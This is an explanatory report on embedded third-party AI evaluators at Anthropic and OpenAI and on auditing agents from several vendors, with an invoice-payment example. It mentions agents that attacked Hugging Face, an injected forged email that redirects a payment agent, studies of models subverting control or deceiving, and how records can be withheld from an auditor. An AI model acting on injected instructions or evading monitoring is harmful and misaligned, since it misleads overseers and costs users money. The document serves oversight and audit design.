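In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wanted these teams to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine both the training process and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its rivals.

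According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, has no penalty for companies that break it, and at first had no deadlines.

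The two companies then had to agree on what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In private, both companies sought significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry their trade secrets to competitors.

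One proposal was to have the company's employees observe the evaluators. Another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both would reduce leaks but could also weaken the evaluation. An engineer may say less about a faulty safeguard with a colleague watching, and a ban on working for two developers would make it harder to compare them. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and the talks were still changing, so its report is better evidence of what the companies wanted than of what they eventually signed.

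Another source, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. This makes the problem difficult even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, the way a company trained a model may explain both why the model is better than a rival's and why it is more likely to deceive people.

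In early December, the six signatories agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract that gives the auditor very little access.

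### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can require redactions.

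METR had already started a detailed assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models free of charge.

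METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depended a good deal on the method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but called this guess substantially uncertain.

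According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. This is plausible, because an account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help others do the same.

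The redactions still matter, especially because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. If the evidence had been clear, a summary from a trusted evaluator might have been enough. Because experts could reasonably disagree about it, other experts needed to see it, and Anthropic's redactions prevented that.

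METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, and can place less trust in conclusions for which METR could not show its reasons. Without this right, readers might have assumed the published evidence was complete.

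### A public report and a private one

METR also saw a private version of the report on the risks of its models that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

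METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was accurate, but readers would probably have pictured a much lower figure, and no outside reader could have known how close it was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's deep access led it to disagree publicly with Anthropic over a number that Anthropic had kept private.

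In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of an earlier risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR objected to the number of people surveyed, the wording and the level of detail, and thought the results gave little evidence about the overall risk. Despite this criticism, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later.

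### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and agreed a separate scope with each. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. It also has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for evaluators.

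Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of these projects whose details are public. For four months, a team of six will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether demanding tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether OpenAI could detect it from the models' reasoning.

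*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a narrower subject, Transluce's plan to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is closer to auditing the company's testing than to testing a model from scratch. It could be very informative if those tests miss problems, but it will not show how the models behave in situations that Transluce has no permission to examine.

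METR will assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards). Mowshowitz quotes terms that let METR sample versions of the model saved during training and read OpenAI's monitoring records. METR decides what to investigate first within the run. The agreement covers only this run but gives METR more freedom than it had in the Hugging Face investigation, where it had to answer a fixed list of questions.

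Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training and help find faults. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but helping engineers fix a model is a different job from auditing it and telling the public whether it is safe.

The table compares four of the arrangements.

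| Arrangement | Time and people | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days in July and August 2026; three people | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied; conversations with nine researchers; no use of the main model | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks to 29 October; about 2.5 full-time staff | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 interviews | No veto; Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
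| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, announced in November; six people | At first, selected models and saved versions, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, announced in November | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

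Every arrangement in the table depends on the developer's agreement, and no law would require OpenAI or Anthropic to renew it. METR took no payment for either of its completed projects, but it did get free use of the developers' models.

### When employees are the evidence

Apollo accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what it learns from OpenAI's staff. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it may publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

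Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. If the logs were missing and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had refused an attestation, but not what the engineer had said. Employees' accounts would therefore be hardest to use when written records were poor, which is when an auditor most needs them.

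The rule also has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may misremember or speak about something outside their own work. Financial auditors similarly ask a company's managers to confirm important statements in writing, and if the managers refuse, the auditors normally decline to give the accounts a clean opinion. Apollo's terms let it do something similar by explaining that it could not reach a conclusion. Readers can decide whether to treat that as a warning, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for unjustified refusals.

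Apollo Research regards its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Honest developers lose little by granting this right, and it would suit smaller vendors too. If C let D see its logs for only two weeks of the year, D could at least tell the company which 50 weeks it had not seen.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed the pilot in ways that could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale also warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding. OpenAI had not refused the evaluation, but its restrictions could make the main question unanswerable.

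The programme also falls short of what Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts his offer of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. An employee can usually follow a problem across systems and ask a colleague about it, while OpenAI's assessors have to stay within an agreed subject. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible, but he reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. He hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman described.

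### Companies outside these arrangements

Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among the accord's six signatories. Not signing is weak evidence that a company refuses evaluators, because the company may have objected to another part of the accord or never been invited. Signing is not strong evidence of openness either, because the signatories gave themselves until the end of December to hire an auditor, and a company that has hired one may still narrow the work, as OpenAI did with Apollo.

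The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave evaluators access and allowed them to describe the terms. These cases are good evidence of how a developer can limit an audit, for instance by restricting its dates or redacting its evidence. They cannot show how often developers refuse access, because a developer that refuses every evaluator leaves no report to study. They also cannot show whether OpenAI and Anthropic are typical, and the two companies may well be more open than most.

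### Whether voluntary access is a real check

Gyges argues that METR cannot act as a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few people, is not independent enough, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

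The objection about independence is weaker when it concerns money. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR does not charge developers for its independent assessments, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can easily operate without their fees. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but also that OpenAI has been interested in acquiring the company as well as in hearing its opinion.

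However, METR needs access more than it needs fees, and only developers can provide access. Its own remarks about the Hugging Face report show that this dependence affects how it writes. The dependence is harder to remove than a financial one because donors can replace lost income but cannot give METR another look at OpenAI's transcripts. It would exist even if METR's staff had no friends at any AI company.

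Developers also have some reason to be cautious about evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached. But a small non-profit that holds secrets from several AI companies is an obvious target. This is one argument for making evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment.

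The best argument for voluntary access is that it has already uncovered facts outsiders could not have learned from public products, including why the agents attacked Hugging Face and that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to two. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish some safety-relevant material because it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can examine this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. METR called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent for investigating such incidents and praised the staff who answered questions during an unusually busy period.

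Gyges's point about authority still holds. A bank cannot send its government supervisors away when it dislikes their questions, and the supervisors can order it to change what it does. An airline does not choose who investigates a crash or which days of flight data they may examine. METR's staff at Anthropic resemble bank supervisors in where they work and what they can see, but they cannot stay against Anthropic's wishes or order changes. If they found a serious danger, they could publish their conclusion, but they would depend on Anthropic, its customers or a government to act on it.

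Some evaluators agree with the critics about this. Jackson and Ford report that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, wrote that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. They add that there is no agreement yet on what a regular system of outside monitoring should look like or how to give it legal force.

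None of the evaluators in these cases lost access over a finding, and METR's criticism in May was followed by more access. But METR's findings so far have embarrassed developers only mildly. Voluntary access will face a harder test when an evaluator concludes that a company should delay a profitable model, because the company could then end the arrangement just when the public most needs to know what the evaluator saw. An agreement could make this harder by setting a minimum term and letting the evaluator publish its findings to date if the company ends the work early.

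## Following a task through AI tools from different vendors

METR and Apollo each examined one developer's systems at a time, but in the invoice example, every invoice passes through agents from three vendors. Even a good audit of each agent would not show whether the three work properly together. When a payment goes wrong, the evidence is also spread across several firms that may have no obligations to one another.

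### Faults between tools

Suppose a German supplier sends an invoice for 1.250 euros, which in Germany means one thousand two hundred and fifty. A's agent copies the figure exactly. B's agent finds the same figure on the order and approves the invoice. C's agent, built for American customers, reads the full stop as a decimal point and pays one euro and twenty-five cents. Auditors who tested each agent separately, using American invoices for C's, would find nothing wrong, because the fault is that nobody agreed on a number format.

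Vendors can also leave a check undone because each thinks the other is responsible for it. B may assume that C checks a supplier's bank details before paying, while C assumes that B checked them before approving the invoice. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) expects many AI systems, perhaps most, to come from several companies working together. He argues that technical standards can settle which company handles each function.

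Testing each agent separately can miss these faults. If each agent handles 99.9 percent of its own test cases correctly and the errors are independent, the chain should get about 99.7 percent right. But if one invoice in 50 comes from Germany, the number format alone would lower that to about 97.7 percent.

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) use the term "system integration audits" for checks on how parts work together. Their cautionary example comes from aviation, where such audits are mandatory. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed how the control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors.

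### What published integration audits cover

Davis and her co-authors looked for AI audits of this kind. In November 2024 they searched six databases for work that mentioned AI or algorithms within three words of "audit" or a related term. They added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. Reviewers screened these by title and abstract, then read the likely ones in full. They kept 58 that examined how an AI system's parts fit together, how it fits its surroundings, or how it connects to other AI systems.

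Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents propose an audit method instead of applying one. The documents use more than 28 approaches to assess 33 qualities. Only five consider completeness (whether a process has all the parts it needs), and none of those five considers it for links between AI systems. Davis and colleagues think lack of access is the likely reason.

They also found that nearly 75 percent of the audits were internal, meaning that the auditors worked for the organisation that builds or uses the system. About a quarter involved outside vendors. Integration audits need evidence from several organisations, and Davis and colleagues conclude that developers and managers often do the auditing because they already have access. Outside auditors of the hiring company Pymetrics examined only one product because they could not get access to others. An audit of AstraZeneca's AI development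 found that relying on partners for data and models limited what the company and its auditors could check.

The 75 percent figure describes published work, so it does not measure how companies audit their systems. It is also uncertain because more than half the documents do not identify the auditor. It may partly restate the finding about vendor involvement, since it is almost exactly the share that remains after removing audits that involved vendors.

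Davis and colleagues point out that intellectual property has not stopped audits in other industries. Under an international programme for medical devices, for example, regulators have full access to the systems they audit. That is a fair reply to a vendor who claims that secrecy makes inspection impossible. But regulators can keep a device off the market until its maker satisfies them, and D, the monitoring firm, has no such power over C.

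The review also contains little about chains like A, B and C. Its examples of linked AI systems are mostly general-purpose models inside specialised products, like E's model inside C's agent. Its search ended the month Anthropic released the first of the two protocols that now connect many agents.

### What MCP carries

That protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The application is the client, and the tool runs on a server. For example, if C's agent uses MCP to look up a supplier in the company's accounting system, C runs the client and the company runs the server.

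The current version of the Model Context Protocol came out on 28 July 2026. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries its own protocol version, the client's name and capabilities, the name of the tool, and the details the tool needs, such as a supplier number. The server sends back a result. Neither side has to explain how it chose the request or produced the result.

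MCP has a logging feature, but it doesn't entitle the client to a log. The Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) lets a server send log messages about a request only if the client asks for them in that request, and even then the server can choose to send none. As a sensible precaution, the messages must leave out passwords, personal information and internal details that could help an attacker.

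The July version also deprecated this feature, so it will still work for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal behind the change argued that ordinary logging tools are mature and do the job better, and recommended OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source system for recording what software does. That makes sense for engineers, but it moves the records further from customers, because MCP's log messages went to the client with the answer, whereas the operator of an OpenTelemetry system chooses where its records go.

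Earlier versions could group a series of requests into a session with its own identifier. The July version also removed sessions so that any available server could handle any request. Anyone who wants to follow a task across several calls now needs some other shared label.

Customers benefit from a new requirement that requests sent over the web show the method and the tool's name in their headers, the part of a message that network equipment reads first. A company can therefore put a gateway (a checkpoint for network traffic) in front of its systems to record or block particular calls without opening the whole message.

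### What A2A carries

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The first stable version dates from March 2026. In August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation.

In A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent, the client, sends it a message, which may start a task with its own number and status. When the task is done, the first agent returns an artifact, such as a finished payment instruction. The client can follow a task's status and list the tasks it has permission to see. D could use this to find out that C's agent had accepted a job, worked on it and marked it complete.

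The designers deliberately kept everything else private. Ghumare writes that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a client does not get its tools, memory, model or internal plan. One goal in an early version of the A2A specification was for agents to cooperate without access to one another's internal state. This is part of A2A's appeal to vendors, since C can work with a competitor's agent without revealing how its own agent works.

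*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional traceability extension that partly addresses this. An agent that supports it returns a structured list of the tools and other agents it called. If C's agent called another agent that also supported the extension, C's list could include that agent's list. But C decides whether to support the extension, and its own software writes the list.

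Neither protocol gives anyone a right to logs. Under A2A's 2025 guidance, clients and servers "SHOULD" take part in shared tracing, but this only describes how well-behaved software works, and D could not sue C for ignoring it. The company could make such guidance enforceable by writing it into its contract, for example by requiring C to return a traceability list with every payment.

### The wrong payment

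In the invoice 12 example, C's agent paid supplier 30 instead of supplier 45. If the company passes every message between the three agents through its own software and keeps copies, it has these records.

| Time | Message | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Company to A | Invoice 12 |
| 09:01 | A to company | Supplier 45, $8,400, order 310 |
| 09:02 | Company to B | A's data and a copy of order 310 |
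| 09:03 | B to company | Invoice matches order; approved |
| 09:04 | Company to C | Pay supplier 45 $8,400 for invoice 12 |
| 09:06 | C to company | Payment 8 is ready: $8,400 to supplier 30 |

An employee then approved payment 8 without noticing that the supplier had changed.

The company can tell from this that A read the invoice correctly, B approved the right order, and C received the right supplier number and amount. The supplier changed during the two minutes that C had the task. The company can also send C the same request again. If C's agent picks supplier 30 every time, C probably has a persistent fault, such as a bad entry in its supplier list. If it picks supplier 45, the company learns only that something was different the first time.

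The records don't show why the supplier changed, and the company needs to know that to choose a repair.

| Missing from the company's records | What it might reveal | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the agent received while working | A forged email claimed that supplier 30 had taken over supplier 45 | Stop the agent from acting on emails |
| The agent's reasoning | It confused two suppliers with similar names | Require an exact match on supplier numbers |
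| Its calls to other services | An outside directory returned old bank details | Use another directory |
| The model version | E replaced the model overnight | Test new versions before using them |

The company could ask C's agent for an explanation, but the agent might give a plausible one that has little to do with what happened. The company could also make all four repairs, but that would cost more and might still miss the real cause.

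Even this much visibility depends on how the company connected the agents. A2A allows B's agent to pass the task directly to C's agent. If it does, the company would see invoice 12 go in and payment 8 come out, but could not tell whether B's or C's agent had changed the supplier.

### One identifier for the whole task

OpenTelemetry could link the vendors' records. It describes a task as a trace of spans. Each span records one step, how long it took and which larger step it belonged to. A program passes the trace's identifier with each request, so the next program can attach its spans to the same trace.

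A Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal, now final, sets a standard place for the trace identifier. It adopts the web's existing format, in which a field called "traceparent" holds the 32-character trace identifier and a 16-character identifier for the step that made the request. According to the MCP documentation, both sides pass the identifier along automatically if they use the project's official Python software. An operator still has to set up an export before anyone can see the spans, which are the records of each step.

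Volkov and Eckel (2025), in *The State of MCP Observability*, demonstrated what a server's own records add to a trace. They had an agent summarise the top article on Hacker News, a technology site, using a separate server to fetch the page. When someone else ran that server, the trace showed one unexplained block of time. When they ran it themselves and connected its records, they could see web requests taking about 350 milliseconds, followed by the conversion of the page to plain text. Both men worked for companies with a commercial interest in such tools, yet they concluded that the internal steps of a server run by someone else stay hidden unless its operator cooperates.

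Programs also need to use the same names for the data they record. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI include fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the agent, and the number of tokens used. For an MCP tool call, Elastic lists the method, the tool's name, the type of operation, and any error. The conventions omit the text of prompts and replies by default because it may be sensitive. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, notes that the MCP conventions are still at the "Development" stage, so the names could change.

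A bad payment can look normal even in a correctly labelled trace. The error field applies only when a call fails, and C's agent produced a valid payment instruction, but for the wrong supplier. D would need the supplier numbers as well as the standard fields to notice the problem.

### Standards for logs and identities

Other proposals deal with what an AI system should log and how to identify the agent that acted.

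| Proposal | Status | What it covers | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | In development | Models, agents, tools, timing and errors | Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source industry body |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft under review in 2025 | Which events an AI system logs, and how to describe them | The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies |
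| IETF work on agents | Mostly early drafts | Who an agent acts for; signed records | Individual engineers and working groups |
| NIST's work on agents | Initiative launched in February 2026 | Agent identity, permissions and security | US government |
| Agent IDs | Research proposals | Which copy of an agent acted, and who is responsible for it | Academic and policy researchers |

ISO/IEC 24970 is the closest of these to a general standard for AI logs. European standards bodies have taken it up because the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs but leaves much of the detail open. If C adopted it, D would know better which events to expect in C's log, but the standard would not entitle D to read the log. Such documents are also hard for outsiders to study. Davis and colleagues left ISO standards out of their review because the standards were inaccessible or underdeveloped.

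The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains many of the internet's technical standards. One from 2020 already lets an access token, the digital pass that a program presents to a service, record who is acting for whom. C's token could show that C's agent was acting for B's agent, which was acting for an employee in the accounts department. Newer drafts would extend these records to AI agents. An IETF working group called SCITT has also designed a public register for signed statements, which gives the signer a receipt and makes later changes detectable. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, so a draft's existence is weak evidence that companies will use it.

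NIST published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026. Among other things, NIST asked how to make agents log their actions and intentions in a way that others can verify. Any guidance it issues in answer would be voluntary unless a law or contract required companies to follow it.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed IDs for AI systems in 2024. Each ID would belong to a particular running copy of an agent and could link to information about the agent's developer, certificates and past incidents. If the same copy had handled invoice 12 and three other bad payments, D would know to look at them together. Businesses could also refuse to deal with agents that had no ID, which would give vendors a reason to adopt IDs. Stephens and colleagues mention a related proposal for public registers of agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

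A2A's signed cards are a step in this direction, because a signature shows that nobody has altered the card since its owner signed it. Ghumare stresses that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the signature. The card also describes a service in general, so it would not show which copy of C's agent prepared payment 8.

### The payment with shared and signed records

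Suppose all three vendors adopt these tools. The company gives invoice 12 a trace identifier. Each vendor records its steps under that identifier and signs the records before sending them to D. If C sends everything, D receives this trace.

| Step | Part of | Recorded by | What happened | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Company | Processed invoice 12 | 360 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | A | Read the invoice | 55 seconds |
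| 3 | 1 | B | Matched it to order 310 | 50 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | C | Prepared payment 8 | 120 seconds |
| 5 | 4 | C | Looked up supplier 45 | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 4 | C | Read an email about a takeover | 3 seconds |
| 7 | 4 | C | Asked E's model which supplier to pay | 20 seconds |
| 8 | 4 | C | Wrote the payment instruction | 1 second |

D can now see that the agent read an email just before it chose a supplier. D can ask for the email, learn that it was forged, and warn the company to stop C's agent from acting on such messages. Without a shared identifier, D would have had to match the three vendors' logs by time and amount, which is hard when a company pays several similar invoices at once.

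In a dispute, the signatures make it hard for C to deny that it sent these records, and a hash chain would let D detect later changes to them. But C could still sign a false record.

C could also leave out step 6 and sign the rest. Every signature would be valid, and D would see an agent that looked up supplier 45, consulted a model and chose supplier 30 for no obvious reason. Real span identifiers are random, so a missing one leaves no gap in the numbering. D couldn't detect the omission from the durations either, because C's four detailed steps add up to 26 of the 120 seconds, which leaves 94 seconds unexplained even in the complete trace. Without step 6, the unexplained time would rise to 97 seconds, and C could attribute all of it to waiting.

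C and E could also withhold information in less obvious ways. C could report the model as "payments-latest", a label that stays the same when the model behind it changes. It could include step 7 but not the question or the answer. It could record only some of its tasks in detail, as is common to save money, and those might not include invoice 12. E might not take part at all, or might start a new trace when C's request arrived, as the web's tracing standard allows at the edge of a private network.

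D's best defence is still a second set of records that C does not control, such as the company's mail server logs. If those logs show that C's agent opened the forged email at 09:05 and C's trace has no such step, D can ask why. METR discovered the missing transcripts at OpenAI in much the same way.

### Recording at the boundary

A company can create more of these second records without C's agreement by giving C's agent access to supplier records, orders and emails only through an MCP server that the company runs. Every time the agent looks something up, it must send the company a request naming the tool and the details it wants. The company would then have its own record of steps 5 and 6, even if C never shared a log. It would still not see the agent's reasoning or its exchange with E.

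At 2,000 payments a month, six messages per payment and 50 kilobytes per message, the company would collect about 600 megabytes a month, which costs almost nothing to store. The larger expense is the staff who build and maintain the gateway. If the gateway fails, payments stop. The records also contain bank details and perhaps personal data, so the company has to protect them and delete them on time.

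The protocols also keep changing. Ghumare warns that A2A's first stable version broke every program written to read the previous format, and that A2A's official JavaScript software took four months to support the new version. MCP is due to have two new versions a year, with the next on 30 March 2027, according to a November 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. A small company may prefer to buy a gateway, but it then has to trust the records of one more vendor.

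### Limiting what C can do

The company could also let C's agent propose payments but not make them. The company would keep the bank credentials and run a simple program that compared each proposal with the original request. For payment 8, the program would find supplier 45 in the request and supplier 30 in the proposal, and hold the payment. This check would work without any information about the forged email, and unlike the employee who approved the payment, the program would not be affected by fatigue.

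A2A has a status for tasks that need further authorization, so C's agent could pause and ask for approval, but it would have to detect when to do so. A check on the company's side works even if the agent makes a mistake or someone has tricked it.

Staff lose time to false alarms, because suppliers do sometimes merge or change banks. If the program held 3 percent of the company's payments and each took ten minutes to review, staff would spend ten hours a month on them. With one wrong payment in 10,000, the company would catch an error about every five months, after about 50 hours of review. At $60 an hour, that is $3,000 per error. This is worth paying to stop a wrong payment of $300,000 but not one of $500, so the company might review only payments above a certain size.

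Such checks work only for mistakes the company can describe in advance. A simple program can compare two supplier numbers, but it can't check whether an agent has ranked job applicants fairly. Spending limits also don't stop C from sending invoice data to another service. To prevent that, the company would have to give C less data, which may make the agent less accurate.

### Doing without C

If neither records nor limits are enough, the company can stop using C's agent without C's consent. C's refusal to share logs is a reasonable ground for doing so when a mistake would be serious and the company could not detect it from the results. The case for dropping the agent is fairly weak for payments, because the company can check the supplier and the amount itself. It is stronger for an agent that decides which insurance claims look fraudulent, since a wrongly rejected customer may never be able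 to prove the mistake.

Leaving C is expensive because the company has to choose a replacement, connect it to A and B, and probably run both agents side by side for a few months to compare them. If the company picks a vendor mainly for its logs, the new agent may make more mistakes than C's did, even if they are well documented. The company could instead keep C's agent for low-risk work, such as drafting messages to suppliers, and use another tool for payments.

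Some of this preparation is worth doing anyway, because a vendor can also cut off a customer. Davis and colleagues report that Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. A company with a tested replacement is better able to withstand such a loss and to press C for its logs.

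The company could also run an open-weight model on its own servers. It would then control the logs, the model version and the timing of updates, but would have to pay for the hardware and for people to keep it secure. If it buys another vendor's agent instead, it should first check whether that vendor also rents its model from E.

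## Proposals for common audit standards

If the company in the invoice example replaces vendor C's agent, it has to renegotiate access for its monitoring firm, D, with the new vendor. The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic also worked under separate agreements. Several groups have drafted common terms that would settle much of this in advance, including who may carry out an audit, what the auditor sees, what it can publish and how it reports results. None of these drafts gives an auditor a right to access the system. They could still make refusals less common, because a vendor may be more willing to grant access on familiar terms than in response to a one-off request.

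### AEF-1

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that an evaluator can complete for each report.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, groups its requirements under five headings and explains how it meets them.

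- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one that customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it tested. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge something important, it states this in its public report.
- **Conflicts of interest.** SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but never accepts money that depends on the result. It discloses who paid, along with other possible conflicts.
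- **Analytic autonomy.** SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the wording. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
- **Transparent methods and results.** The report lists the tests, tools, settings and results, and how long SecureBio had the model.
- **Sensitive information.** SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property, and indicates whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Developers cannot remove results because they are unfavourable.

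In the part on conflicts, Section 2.2 bars the developer from having organisational or financial control of the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it, as Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* explains. Section 2.4 requires disclosure of potential conflicts, such as shares in the developer or a second job there.

AEF-1 binds only the evaluators who adopt it. D could adopt it without C's agreement, but could not meet the access clause unless C cooperated. If C refused, D would have to report that its access was insufficient or decline the work. AEF-1 is therefore more useful against a vendor who wants a favourable report to show customers than against one who wants no report.

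The Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce chairs the Forum, SecureBio helped write the standard, and METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed too. Their use of AEF-1 shows that evaluators can work with it but is little evidence of wider acceptance.

### Gaps in the conflict rules

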